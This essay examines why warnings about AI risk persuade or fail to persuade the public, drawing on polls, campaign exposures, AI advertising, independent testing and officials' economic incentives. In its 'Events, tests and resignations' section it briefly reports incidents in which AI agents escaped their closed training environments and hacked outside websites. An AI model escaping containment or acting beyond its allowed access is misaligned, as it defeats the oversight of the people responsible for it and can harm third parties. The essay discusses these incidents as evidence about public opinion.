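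The loop may do less damage to warnings about AI than to other warnings. Someone who now suspects that AI is manipulating her already accepts part of the AI expert's warning. The water regulator gets no such benefit. She loses credibility because of a campaign about another subject, and people who study AI risk would probably miss this harm if they polled only on AI.

Narrower warnings seem safer, since the one Orchinik and Rand tested, about chatbots that argue one side, barely changed general trust in AI. An expert could describe a particular trick and how to spot it, instead of telling people they can't believe anything.

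Secret AI campaigns would be more dangerous to the cause they support. If a group used thousands of fake accounts to spread the case for AI risk and a journalist exposed it, opponents would have a real example of what David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Companies also pay to reassure people about AI. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. As with McKenna's one-sided supply of arguments, a listener who knows that both sides are paying should look for information that neither side has an interest in giving her. Asking a chatbot is an imperfect way to do that, since the company behind it is a party to the dispute.

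### Events, tests and resignations

The share of Americans who made AI a top-five priority rose from 11 percent in August 2026 to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. In September, Coxon's resignation made headlines and the heads of AI companies called for independent testing. The Associated Press also described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed environments where companies were training them and hacked outside websites. By contrast, Pew's measure of concern hardly changed over three years of argument.

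The evidence doesn't yet show that events persuade people when arguments don't. Pew's latest survey came before September, and it measures how concerned people are, not how much priority they give the issue. The events also came with a lot of argument about what they meant. An experiment could separate the effects of events and arguments by giving some people the argument for AI risk, others a report of an incident, and others both. It could also vary the source, using a company head, an employee who had just resigned, a university researcher or an openly labelled AI. I expect the researcher to be the most persuasive, though the source may matter little for a single message, as Gallegos and colleagues found when they changed the label on policy arguments.

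An incident has one clear advantage over an argument, because people can check whether it happened. A company that reports its own product's misbehaviour also appears to be speaking against its own interest. Serazio could reply that an AI able to break into websites sounds impressive to customers. The report supports only part of the warning, since it shows that the company's controls failed but not that a later failure would kill anyone.

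Independent tests avoid some of these problems because the tester has nothing to sell and another laboratory can repeat the work. The public also prefers independent experts to companies. Companies could make their own warnings more believable by giving something up. OpenAI has said that it recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would set it back in a race with competitors, but unless outsiders can confirm the pause, it is no stronger evidence than another essay.

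### Officials have other ways to check

A government can check the warning in a resignation letter, rather than take it on trust, by testing the model, questioning the engineers and hiring people who understand the answers. The Associated Press reports that the Trump administration already evaluates some companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, although the president dismisses the danger.

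Officials also have economic reasons to resist expert warnings about AI, however well supported, so their disbelief can't be blamed simply on a flood of persuasive AI text. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and the administration has made deals that tie the economy more closely to AI companies. These incentives don't show that the officials are wrong, and someone who doubts the danger could reasonably worry about losing that growth, or a lead over China, for nothing.

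Public belief still matters, because voters can punish politicians who ignore a warning. But many voters doubt that anyone will act well on it. Labow reports that 39 percent of Americans trust neither party to handle AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and The Next Web reports that 67 percent of them had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. A voter can believe the warning and still put inflation first, because she thinks her vote might affect prices.
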